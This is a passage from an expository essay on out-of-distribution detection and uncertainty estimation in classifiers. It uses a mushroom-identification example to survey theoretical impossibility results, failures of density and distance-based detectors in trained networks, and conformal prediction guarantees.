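In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) tried to explain why detectors often do reasonably well in practice. Chaudhuri also co-wrote the remark about the impossibility of uncertainty estimation. The paper distinguishes two standards of learning. In uniform learning, some number of examples, fixed in advance, is enough in every possible world. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm always stops with a good detector, but in some worlds it may need far more examples than any number fixed in advance.

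Even by the second standard, a lack of overlap is not enough. Garov and Chaudhuri consider detectors that each flag a single number between 0 and 1 and accept all the others. These detectors have a VC dimension of only 1, which makes them about as inflexible as possible. But any finite sample of familiar numbers leaves infinitely many numbers unseen, and the foreign number could be any of those. This example refuted a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough if a perfect detector exists.

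The same paper shows that if all we know is that there is no overlap, no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below $\alpha(1 - \alpha)$. When 10% of inputs are foreign, this limit is 9%. An untrained detector that accepts every input has a risk of 10%, so training on familiar inputs can guarantee an improvement of at most one percentage point.

The paper also contains the no-free-lunch theorem for OOD detection. It assumes that there are arbitrarily large collections of inputs for which every division into familiar and foreign occurs in some possible world, and that the possible worlds differ freely in how common each input is. Unlike the theorems from the 1990s, it doesn't treat all worlds as equally likely. Under these assumptions uniform learning is impossible, for a reason similar to the earlier count of labellings. If the team has seen 1,000 photographs out of such a collection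 of 10,000, each of the other 9,000 is familiar in some of the worlds that fit the sample and foreign in others.

Garov and Chaudhuri then examine which further assumptions make learning possible.

| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap of known size between familiar and foreign inputs | Possible | Possible if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
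| No overlap, and either the familiar or the foreign density is smooth to a known degree | Possible | Possible if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex and has a density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions |

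When the gap has a known size $\tau$, the detector can accept any input within a distance $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts a foreign input, and it flags fewer and fewer familiar ones as the sample grows.

If the region of familiar inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, a detector can safely accept everything between training examples. But accepting only these points fails when nearly all familiar inputs lie on the edge of a disc, because the shape spanned by a finite sample touches the edge only at the sampled points, and the next input will probably fall just outside that shape. The last assumption in the table excludes such cases, since a distribution with a density assigns zero probability to the edge.

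These geometrical assumptions depend on how the features are weighted, because the weights determine the distance used to measure a gap of size $\tau$. The gap between mushrooms under pines and mushrooms under oaks is wide only if the type of tree gets a lot of weight. The team also has to know $\tau$ before it sees any foreign inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that such gaps may exist between the representations that a suitably trained network computes, which makes this an assumption about the network.

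Overall, they think OOD detection may be more feasible than the earlier theory suggested, because real data may have convenient properties of this kind and benchmarks may contain average cases rather than the worst ones. They leave to later work the question of whether this explains why practical methods succeed.

### Does rarity show that an input is foreign?

Some detectors use a generative model, which learns to estimate $p(x)$ from familiar inputs, and flag any input where this density is low. But Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe a model trained on pictures of clothing that gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. They found that such models learn correlations between nearby pixels, along with other generic image properties that aren't specific to the training data.

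This suggests that a better model would solve the problem. However, Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, showed that even a model with no errors at all gives no guarantee. Density is probability per unit, so it depends on the units. If $f$ converts one measurement $x$ into another without losing information, the density in the new units is

$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

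Density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together. With several features, the Jacobian determinant, which measures the change in volume, replaces $f'(x)$.

Suppose the widths of mushroom caps follow a bell curve. The team could record each width as $x$, the number of standard deviations from the mean, or as the percentile $u = \Phi(x)$, the share of mushrooms with narrower caps. Each number determines the other, so they contain the same information. The density of $x$ is 0.399 at the mean and 0.0044 at three standard deviations above it, which is 90 times lower, so a detector would flag the wide cap. Converting to percentiles divides the density of $x$ by the slope of $\Phi$, which equals that same density, so the density of $u$ is 1 everywhere. The average cap and the very wide one then have the same density, which gives no reason to flag either.

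A cap at the 99.87th percentile is still extreme, but calling it extreme means treating the ends of the scale as special, and the density of $u$ doesn't support that. The widest 2.5% and narrowest 2.5% of caps together make up 5% of all mushrooms, and so do the 5% closest to the average. Le Lan and Dinh point out that there are infinitely many ways to mark off the same share of a distribution as anomalous. Someone who knows how mushrooms grow may have good reasons to suspect the extremes, but those reasons don't come from the density.

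The construction also works with many features. It replaces the first feature with its percentile, then the second with its percentile among inputs with the same value of the first, and so on. Under mild conditions, this makes any density flat. Le Lan and Dinh show that other changes of coordinates can rank points by density in any order, including the reverse of the original. Some researchers had proposed flagging inputs with unusually high or unusually low density, but this test also flags nothing in flat coordinates, because every input has the same density.

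Le Lan and Dinh's argument assumes that, with unlimited data, the inputs that count as anomalous should not depend on which of several equivalent descriptions we use. Classification satisfies this principle, because a mushroom is poisonous whether we record its width or that width's percentile. A defender of density could reject the principle for anomaly detection and argue that pixels, or the features of some network, are the right description. Le Lan and Dinh don't rule this out, but they want it stated openly as an assumption.

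The result is also limited by its assumption that the density is above zero everywhere. An input with a density of exactly zero has zero density in any coordinates, so a perfect model would identify it as foreign. Garov and Chaudhuri's theorem applies to this case, the one without overlap, because no finite sample can show exactly where the density is zero.

### Foreign compared with what?

Li and colleagues object to density for a different reason. The aim is to find out whether an input is more likely to come from somewhere else, which depends on the density of the foreign inputs as well. By Bayes' rule,

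$$\frac{P(\text{foreign} \mid x)}{P(\text{familiar} \mid x)} = \frac{\alpha}{1 - \alpha} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Using the ratio solves the problem with percentiles, but the training data contain no information about $p_{\text{out}}$.

They illustrate this with familiar inputs from a bell curve around 0 and foreign inputs from a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is then $e^{2x - 2}$, which increases with $x$. A density detector flags an input at −3 because it is rare among familiar inputs, but it is about 3,000 times more likely under the familiar distribution than under the foreign one. An input at 2 is less rare among familiar inputs, but it is about seven times more likely to be foreign than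 familiar if both sources are equally common. If the foreign inputs were centred on −2 instead, these judgments would be reversed, although the training data would be the same.

Li and colleagues also ask which centre would make the bell curve the best detector here. The correct centre of 0 describes the familiar data perfectly and gives quite a good AUROC of about 0.86. But detection keeps improving as the centre moves towards minus infinity, even though the model describes the data worse and worse. The AUROC rises to about 0.92 because the model's density then falls steadily as $x$ increases, as a good detector's should.

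*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proved that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without assumptions about which foreign distributions are relevant. Suppose that the foreign inputs are all copies of one familiar photograph. For any score of strangeness, the AUROC averaged over choices of that photograph from the familiar distribution is exactly 0.5, because the average compares random pairs of photographs from the same distribution, and each photograph in a pair is equally likely to score higher. A score that does better than 0.5 for some photographs must therefore do worse for others.

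Copies of a familiar photograph are arguably not what people mean by foreign inputs. Zhang and colleagues would probably agree, since they require assumptions about relevance for this reason. They attribute the observed failures of generative models to errors in estimating the density, whereas Le Lan and Dinh hold that the problem goes beyond such errors. These views are compatible. Pictures of clothing and handwritten digits look so different that a correct density over pixels should separate them, so a model's failure to do so is probably due to a bad estimate. But even a correct density might not separate the pine forest's mushrooms from similar ones in the next valley.

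### Possible shifts and actual ones

All of these theorems concern every shift in some class, so a single bad case is enough to prove them. The bad case can be a reversed rule from colour to poison, a foreign number that happened to be missing from the sample, or a set of copies. Like the older no-free-lunch theorems, these results establish only the weak version of the sceptical claim, because they don't show how often such cases occur.

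Garg and colleagues proved that no method works for every shift, but they also proposed one that often works. It finds the confidence level below which the share of old inputs equals the classifier's error rate on those inputs. The share of new inputs below the same level is then the estimated error rate on the new inputs. They tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using new versions that other researchers had gathered or drawn in a different style. For one standard network, the estimated accuracy was off by 0.8 percentage points on average.

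Some of the method's assumptions are visible in a simple model with one feature that determines the label and one spurious feature. The method's accuracy estimate stays correct if only the strength of the spurious correlation changes, but it is too high if the values of the determining feature move closer to the boundary between the classes.

The estimates were worse when the new photographs showed subtypes of the familiar classes that were absent from training. On four datasets of this kind, the average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.2 to 10.3 when the subtypes were the same. Every other method tested had larger errors on the new subtypes. A mushroom picker in an unfamiliar wood is likely to meet new subtypes, so the average error over all shifts may be a poor guide to the error in her case.

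## Do trained networks fail in the way the claim predicts?

The picker in an unfamiliar wood needs a warning about the mushroom in her hand, so the classifier has to score each photograph separately. Experiments on trained networks can measure how often such scores miss an unfamiliar input, which the theorems don't establish, and can help explain why. If the sceptical argument applies to real networks, many misses should come from features that the network dropped or weighted wrongly because its training data gave no reason to do otherwise.

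### Two ways to score an input

A neural network classifier works in two stages. Most of its layers turn the photograph into a representation $r(x)$, which is a list of hundreds of numbers or more. The last layer then adds these numbers up with different weights for each label $k$, which gives a total $z_k$ called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}.$$

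The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the largest of these probabilities, and Li and colleagues report that more elaborate scores rarely do much better. A mushroom with a logit of 3 for "poisonous" and 0 for "edible" gets probabilities of 95% and 5%, so its uncertainty is 0.05. Logits of 103 and 100 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. The probabilities of the known labels always add up to one, so no probability is left for the object being something else, such as a pine cone.

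Other detectors measure how far $r(x)$ lies from the representations of the training examples. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance. Let $\mu_c$ be the average representation of the training examples with label $c$, and let the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describe how much the representations vary around these averages in each direction. The score is

$$D(x) = \min_c\,(r(x) - \mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (r(x) - \mu_c).$$

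If the numbers in the representation vary independently, this score is the weighted distance from the discussion of similarity, with each number weighted by one divided by its variance. A difference of 5 adds 25 to the score if the number has a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 if the standard deviation is 10. The score therefore assumes that a feature matters in proportion to how unusual its value is. That assumption failed for the input (1, 1000), but it might still hold for the features that a network has learned.

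### Dropped features and wrong weights

Li and colleagues tested this on four networks trained on ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 classes. They used three foreign collections: ImageNet-OOD (photographs from other classes), iNaturalist (plants and animals), and Textures (surfaces such as striped cloth). For each network and collection, they used examples of both familiar and foreign representations to train a linear classifier, called an "oracle", to separate the two. The oracle therefore has an advantage over a real detector, which has only familiar examples to learn from.

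Even the oracle could not clearly separate ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet. This suggests that the networks had discarded some of the features that distinguish the two sets of photographs, just as the mushroom classifier may discard information about gills. Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses the representation. That is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate representations that the linear oracle cannot.

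The Mahalanobis distance did much worse than the oracle, so it was also failing to use information in the representation. Li and colleagues found the directions in which the familiar and foreign representations, taken together, vary most, and computed the distance using only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the two transformer networks it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. The ordinary distance had given too much weight to directions that don't help distinguish familiar from foreign photographs.

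However, nobody could have chosen these directions without the foreign photographs. The 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved its detection but made the detection of iNaturalist and Textures considerably worse. Two refined versions of the distance are designed to discount irrelevant directions using familiar data alone, but they gave the transformers little or no benefit. A closer fit to the familiar data didn't help either. As Li and colleagues gradually replaced $\Sigma$ for one network with a matrix that weights every direction equally, the model fit the familiar data less and less well, yet its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

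In a smaller experiment, detection nearly failed because the network dropped the feature that mattered. Li and colleagues trained a network on small photographs of planes, cats and trucks, and it labelled 95% of new ones correctly. When they showed it dogs, its representations of them almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A network can separate cats from planes and trucks using features that all furry animals share. Reweighting can do little to help a detector here, because the representation contains hardly anything that distinguishes a dog from a cat.

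### What the output probabilities measure

The last layer computes its probabilities from the same representation, so a dog whose representation resembles a cat's gets a cat's probabilities. Output-based scores have another problem, because a low top probability means that the network doesn't clearly favour one of its labels, not that the photograph belongs to none of them.

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes at once. Networks are uncertain how to label these photographs, even though the photographs come from the same source as the training data. When Li and colleagues used output-based scores to distinguish them from ImageNet-OOD images, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The networks also made the opposite error and were as confident about striped surfaces as about familiar photographs. Every output-based score was close to chance at detecting the striped surfaces.

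Engineers usually turn a score into a decision by setting a threshold at which the system accepts 95% of familiar inputs. At this threshold, the top probability missed an average of 66.5% of the foreign photographs across 14 networks and the three collections. Three other output-based scores each missed over 60%. ResNet-50, a widely used network, missed 77% of ImageNet-OOD, 70% of iNaturalist and 66% of Textures.

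A detector can miss this many and still have a respectable AUROC. If the scores of familiar and foreign inputs follow two bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.78 misses about 71% of foreign inputs at this threshold. A picker who relied on it would get a confident label for about seven in ten mushrooms of unknown kinds. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would still miss about a quarter of foreign inputs.

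Missing a foreign input is not always a mistake, though. Li and colleagues also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On sentences from image captions, which were not in its training data, output-based scores missed at least 95% of the inputs, no better than flagging 5% at random. But the task and the three possible labels were the same as in training, so many of the confident answers may have been correct. By contrast, any label the network could give a photograph from an unknown class would be wrong.

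### Adding foreign examples to the training data

One remedy is to include some foreign inputs in training and teach the network to be uncertain about them. This method is called outlier exposure. Training then minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big],$$

where $f(x)$ stands for the network's output, $\ell$ is a penalty for differing from the target, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the outliers. The target for a familiar input is its label $y$. For an outlier it is $u$, which gives every label the same probability.

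Li and colleagues trained one network with outlier exposure and another normally, both on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most foreign collections. It did not help with handwritten digits, probably because they look so unlike the photographs used as outliers. It also made the network less accurate on familiar photographs. Accuracy fell by over 10% on photographs of familiar classes that came from other sources or had added noise, blur or fog.

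A mushroom team would face the same trade-off. If it used strange fungi from an oak wood as outliers, the network might learn to be uncertain about everything that grows under oaks, including red caps it would otherwise have labelled correctly. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the surrounding trees matter for classifying the mushrooms.

The team could instead add a third label, "something else", but its success also depends on the choice of examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of something else. The network then gave bottles and cans the third label, but did not reliably do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes. They conclude that the examples must represent the inputs the system will later receive. They consider this unrealistic in many cases, such as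 self-driving cars, where new kinds of surprises keep occurring.

Collecting more familiar data can even make detection worse. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained only the last layer of a network to label planes, dogs and trucks. They computed a probability distribution over this layer's weights and used it to estimate epistemic uncertainty. As they added training examples, the distribution narrowed and detection of foreign inputs got worse. They argue that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity for detecting them, because unlimited familiar data would remove it while foreign inputs would still exist.

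This argument works for a single layer whose weights the data can determine, but not for every rule a team might consider. Two rules that differ only under oaks fit any number of photographs taken under pines equally well, so a system that kept both would remain uncertain about oaks.

### Confidence far from the training data

All of these experiments depend on the choice of foreign collection. Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, proved a more general result about classifiers built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear on either side of zero. Together, the units divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions. Within each region the logits are a linear function of the input,

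$$z(x) = Vx + a,$$

with a matrix $V$ and a vector $a$ that are constant within the region and can differ between regions.

Suppose that one feature $x_d$ grows without limit while the others stay fixed. The input then moves along a straight line, which can't re-enter a convex region after leaving it. Because the number of regions is finite, the input eventually stays in one region. There, the logit of each label $k$ changes at a constant rate $v_{kd}$. If $V$ contains no zeros, the probabilities settle at fixed values. If the rates of the labels also differ from one another, the gap between the logit with the highest rate and every other logit keeps growing, so the probability of that label approaches 1.

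The input (1, 1000) came from an example in which the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$. Suppose a network has learned this rule almost perfectly, so that the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative" is $5x_1 + 0.01x_2$. In the training data $x_2$ is rarely outside the range −3 to 3, so the second term rarely exceeds 0.03 in magnitude, and removing it would barely reduce the training loss. For the input (−1, 0) the difference is −5, and the network correctly gives "negative" a probability of 99.3%. For (−1, 1000) the difference is +5, and "positive" gets 99.3%. If $x_2$ is still irrelevant at such values, this answer is wrong, but the network is as confident as before.

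Ulmer and Cinà extended the theorem to ensembles and to methods that run one network several times with random changes. They considered four uncertainty scores, including the top probability and two that measure disagreement. Each score stops changing once the input is far enough from the training data. A single network normally ends up completely confident, but the theorem allows several networks to settle on different labels, which can leave the final uncertainty high. Ulmer and Cinà also plotted the uncertainty of several methods on artificial data. Most had large regions of constant uncertainty that extended far beyond the data, though the effect was weaker for an ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ.

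The theorem applies less directly to photographs than to blood tests, because pixel values have a maximum and so no photograph can be infinitely far from the training data. Ulmer and Cinà also leave open whether the result holds for features with discrete values, and for networks that use a popular smooth alternative to the ReLU. Still, the theorem identifies a cause of overconfidence that doesn't depend on the particular problem. The training data don't determine what happens at $x_2 = 1000$, so the architecture does, by extrapolating in a straight line. This is an inductive assumption, though nobody chose it because it seemed true of mushrooms or patients.

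### Networks that preserve distances

A distance-based score avoids this problem if the representation keeps changing as the feature changes, because the distance then keeps growing. But if the network has dropped that feature because the labels didn't require it, an unfamiliar input may have the same representation as a familiar one. Researchers call this feature collapse, and the dogs among the cats are an example. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) compared several methods meant to prevent it in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*.

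Some of these methods make the network "distance-aware", which means that the distances between representations should roughly match those between inputs. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$c_1\,\lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert r(x) - r(x') \rVert \;\le\; c_2\,\lVert x - x' \rVert,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The lower bound prevents collapse, because two different inputs can't have the same representation. The upper bound prevents a tiny change in the photograph from causing a huge change in the representation.

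DUQ, which comes from the 2020 paper with the input (1, 1000), adds a penalty during training if the representation reacts too strongly or too weakly to small changes in the input. Its uncertainty score is the distance to the nearest class centre. SNGP and DDU limit how far each layer can stretch distances. In a network whose layers add a correction $g(x)$ to their input, this also provides a lower bound. If $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $L < 1$, then

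$$\lVert (x + g(x)) - (x' + g(x')) \rVert \ge (1 - L)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert,$$

since the corrections can cancel at most a share $L$ of the original distance. SNGP then replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain away from its training examples. DDU fits a bell curve to the representations of each class and flags inputs that have a low density.

The table compares each method's AUROC with that of a plain network using an output-based score, in three of the tests by Postels and colleagues.

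| Familiar inputs | Foreign inputs | Plain network | DUQ | SNGP | DDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

All three methods did much better than the plain network when clothing was familiar and digits were foreign. With the roles reversed, the differences were small, and DDU did worse than the plain network. On CIFAR-10, only SNGP averaged higher than the plain network, and the difference was well within the variation between training runs.

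If preserving distances explained the methods' successes, a stricter constraint should improve detection. Postels and colleagues varied the strength of the constraint and found no such relationship. They suspect the choice of distance is to blame. The methods usually compare photographs pixel by pixel, and these distances may not reflect meaningful differences. Moving a mushroom slightly to the left can change more pixels than giving it different gills. The constraint preserves some of the difference in gills, but it also preserves the difference in position, and it weights both without regard to whether they help identify poisonous mushrooms.

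Postels and colleagues also tested MIR, a method that doesn't rely on pixel distances in this way. During training, a second part of the network reconstructs the image from the representation, so the representation must keep more information. Putting more emphasis on reconstruction went with better detection on handwritten digits, but with worse detection in some further tests. Keeping more features therefore doesn't guarantee better detection, because the detector still has to weight them.

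Their last test was closer to practical use. They trained networks to label every pixel in midday views from a car in a driving simulator, then lowered the sun step by step until it was below the horizon. They measured how well each uncertainty score ranked the images by the accuracy of the labels, on a scale from 0 for a random ranking to 100 for a perfect one. The plain network scored 26, SNGP 67 and MIR 73. In low light, networks often labelled the sky as a building, and the plain network was the most confident in this mistake.

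An older method called Monte Carlo dropout scored 91. It runs the same network several times with randomly chosen units switched off and treats the variation in the answers as uncertainty. A useful estimate was therefore possible for this shift, even though none of these networks had been trained on images of dusk. However, this is an easier case than a new kind of mushroom, because the streets, cars and buildings were still there and the light changed gradually from that in the training images.

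### Near and far

Foreign inputs that look very different from the training data should be easier to catch. We can test this with a recent benchmark in *probly*, where Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on foreign collections that researchers had classified as near or far. For networks trained on ImageNet, the near collections were SSB-hard, whose classes are easy to confuse with familiar ones, and NINCO, which people had checked by hand to exclude familiar classes. The far collections were iNaturalist and Textures. The table shows AUROC values for some of the methods.

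| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| DUQ | not tested | not tested | 0.857 | 0.902 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Highest of all methods | 0.806 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

Every value in the table is well above 0.5, and on CIFAR-10 the plain network separates far inputs from familiar ones quite well. The methods with the highest values keep several candidate predictions instead of one. The distance-aware methods again have mixed results. DDU beats the plain network in three of the four columns but is much worse on near inputs for ImageNet, and SNGP is worse than the plain network in all four.

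On ImageNet, distance makes almost no difference to the plain network. Results also vary widely between the collections behind each average. The ensemble detected NINCO, which counts as near, better (AUROC 0.849) than Textures (0.825) or iNaturalist (0.815), which count as far. On SSB-hard, which also counts as near, its AUROC was 0.717. People decide what counts as near by their own sense of similarity, and a network's representation need not weight features in the same way.

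The same networks do much better when the inputs come from a familiar source. Hofman and colleagues also let each network abstain on the ImageNet photographs it was least certain about. Averaged over all abstention rates, the plain network was right on 92.7% of the photographs it labeled, and the best method on 93.5%. Here the assumption that new inputs come from the same process as the training data is true, and even the simplest score is useful.

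### Is the question wrong or the data insufficient?

These results count against the strong version of the sceptical claim, at least as a general statement. AUROC values of 0.9 on foreign photographs and a score of 91 in the driving simulator would be hard to explain if no useful estimate were available in practice. Whether an estimate is useful depends on how much harm a miss would do. A detector with an AUROC of 0.78 could help a team decide which photographs to send to an expert first, but it would be a poor safeguard for someone deciding whether to eat the mushrooms.

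The weak version of the claim is only that no method works for every possible shift, which no experiment can establish. But the experiments do answer the objection that the bad cases are contrived. Standard detectors missed dogs and striped cloth, ordinary things that any person would tell apart from the training examples. The causes of these failures also fit the argument, since some networks lacked the feature that mattered, and others represented it but gave the detector no information for picking it out.

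Li and colleagues interpret their results differently. They argue that existing methods fail because they address the wrong question, not because detection is fundamentally difficult. A distance-based score measures how unusual a representation is, and an output-based score measures how uncertain the predicted label is. Neither measures the probability that the input comes from a different distribution from the training data. They recommend methods that try to estimate this probability directly.

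This diagnosis seems right, but it is closer to the sceptical position than it sounds. By Bayes' rule, the probability they want to estimate depends on what foreign inputs look like, which the training data don't reveal. Li and colleagues write that the definition of OOD is "ultimately user-defined". They imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that tracks how common each breed is will typically rate a dog as about 100 times stranger than a cat. The model should ignore breeds and track only whether the animal is a cat or a dog if the aim is to detect other kinds of animal, but not if the aim is to detect new breeds. So someone has to decide which differences matter before the detector can be right or wrong.

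The oracle shows how much such a decision can help. It used the same representations as the Mahalanobis distance but did much better, because examples of foreign inputs determined which features it used. This supports the conclusion that informative estimates need an inductive assumption, but not that people can rarely justify such an assumption. A team that knows which fungi grow in the next valley could supply many of the examples. It would still need a representation that includes the features that distinguish those fungi, and Li and colleagues found that larger networks trained on more data drop fewer such features, although the improvement is slow.

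## What can be had by assuming that new inputs relate to old ones in a known way?

A team can rarely list every fungus that a picker might bring in, but it may know something about how the new mushrooms relate to the old ones. Several assumptions of this kind lead to exact guarantees. The five below are ordered roughly from one that names no particular feature to one that limits how much each feature can matter. The order isn't strictly logical, since covariate shift, for example, allows changes that the first assumption rules out.

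### Exchangeability and the rate of novelty

Cases are exchangeable if every order of arrival is equally probable, so that swapping the new case with any old one would not change the probability. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are mushrooms drawn from a well-mixed basket without being put back. Exchangeability implies that whatever sets the new mushroom apart from the old ones, such as the date or the picker's route, has no systematic connection with how it looks or whether it is poisonous.

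This assumption is enough to estimate how often something new will turn up. Suppose a mycologist identifies 1,000 mushrooms from the pine forest, and 30 of them are each the only example of their species in the sample. The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next mushroom belongs to an unseen species at 30/1,000, or 3%. Alan Turing devised the estimate during the Second World War, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

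To see why it works, imagine that the team picks one more mushroom. The last mushroom is as likely as any other to be the only one of its species. If $N_1$ is the number of species that occur exactly once among all $n + 1$ mushrooms, then

$$P(\text{the last mushroom's species is new}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{n + 1}.$$

The team has seen only the first $n$ mushrooms, so it uses the share of those whose species appears only once, which is nearly the same for a large sample. Researchers have since used this share to bound how often language models invent facts.

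The estimate doesn't require a description of the novelties, but someone still has to decide what counts as a kind. If the mycologist sorts by species, the estimate is 3%. If she sorts by colour, there are two kinds with hundreds of examples each, and the estimate is 0%. If she treats every distinct photograph as its own kind, the estimate is 100%. Each figure is reasonable for its own definition of a kind, but none shows whether that sort of novelty is related to poison. The figures are also rates for the whole forest, so they don't help a picker recognize the unfamiliar mushroom in her basket.

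### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses exchangeability to make a guarantee about labels. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a common version that predicts a number with a margin of error. For mushrooms, where the answer is a label, the steps are as follows.

1. The team trains the classifier on some of its tested mushrooms and holds back $m$ others, say 999.
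2. For each held-back mushroom it computes a score $s_i = 1 - \hat p(y_i \mid x_i)$, where $\hat p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
3. It chooses an error rate $\alpha$ that it will tolerate, sorts the scores from low to high, and takes the one in position $\lceil (1 - \alpha)(m + 1) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$. For $\alpha = 5\%$ this is the 950th score.
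4. For a new photograph $x$ it reports every label that would score no higher than the threshold, $C(x) = \{y : 1 - \hat p(y \mid x) \le \hat q\}$.

The set $C(x)$ can contain one label, both or neither. If the new mushroom is exchangeable with the held-back ones, then

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $X$ is the new photograph and $Y$ its correct label. Statisticians call this probability the coverage. The proof is short. The new mushroom's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and in 950 of them the set contains the correct label.

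The guarantee comes from exchangeability and holds for any classifier, so the team doesn't have to know whether colour or spots indicate poison. A poor classifier makes the sets less informative, because it gives high scores to many correct labels, which raises the threshold and puts both labels in more of the sets.

The method does require that the new mushroom come from the same source as the earlier ones. If the relationship between colour and poison is reversed under the oaks, the prediction sets for oak mushrooms may never contain the correct label, and the calculation would not reveal the problem.

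Even in the pine forest, coverage differs from the error rate of the answers a picker acts on. Suppose the team tolerates 10% errors and half the sets contain both labels. Those sets can't be wrong, so all the errors may fall on the other half, where one label in five would be wrong.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that choose among fixed options, with a target error rate of 10% on the questions they answer. The tests included unfamiliar topics, changed frequencies of the correct answers, and reworded options. When the models answered only if the conformal set contained a single option, their error rate exceeded the target in 9 to 14 of 27 tests. Some of these failures may have occurred because coverage differs from the error rate on answered questions, rather than because of the shift. When the models instead used a score trained to predict errors,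 with a threshold certified on separate data, their error rate exceeded the target in only 3 to 5 tests. Saeed and colleagues guarantee that threshold only for data exchangeable with the calibration data, and write that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts.

### Coverage on average and for each mushroom

Conformal coverage is an average over the forest, so it can be high even when coverage on unusual inputs is low. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, illustrate this with two independent quantities $x$ and $y$ that both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because they are independent, a sensible 90% interval for $y$ would be the same for every $x$. But the smallest region that contains 90% of the pairs is a disc around the origin. If we use this disc to predict $y$ from $x$, it covers the true $y$ 90% of the time on average, but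 about 97% of the time at $x = 0$, 56% at $x = 2$, and never beyond $x = 2.15$.

A picker would prefer a guarantee for the mushroom in her hand. Formally, she wants

$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

for every distribution and almost every $x$, which statisticians call conditional coverage. Lei and Wasserman proved that no useful method can provide it when inputs vary continuously. If the method predicts a number, its intervals must be infinitely long at essentially every input that has no positive probability of occurring exactly.

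Barber and colleagues explain that without further assumptions we can't exclude a sudden jump at a photograph $x$. A small enough region around $x$ will almost certainly contain none of the training data. A second world could be the same except that every mushroom in this region has the opposite label. A method will almost always receive the same data in both worlds, so it must return a set that is adequate in both. If it guarantees 95% conditional coverage, its set at $x$ must contain "poisonous" about 95% of the time and "edible" about 95% of the time, and therefore both at least about 90% of the time.

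This is a small version of the sceptical argument, in which two rules fit the data but disagree about one input. The argument holds even without a distribution shift. Digital photographs are not strictly continuous, but the same reasoning works for any photograph too rare to have appeared in the sample.

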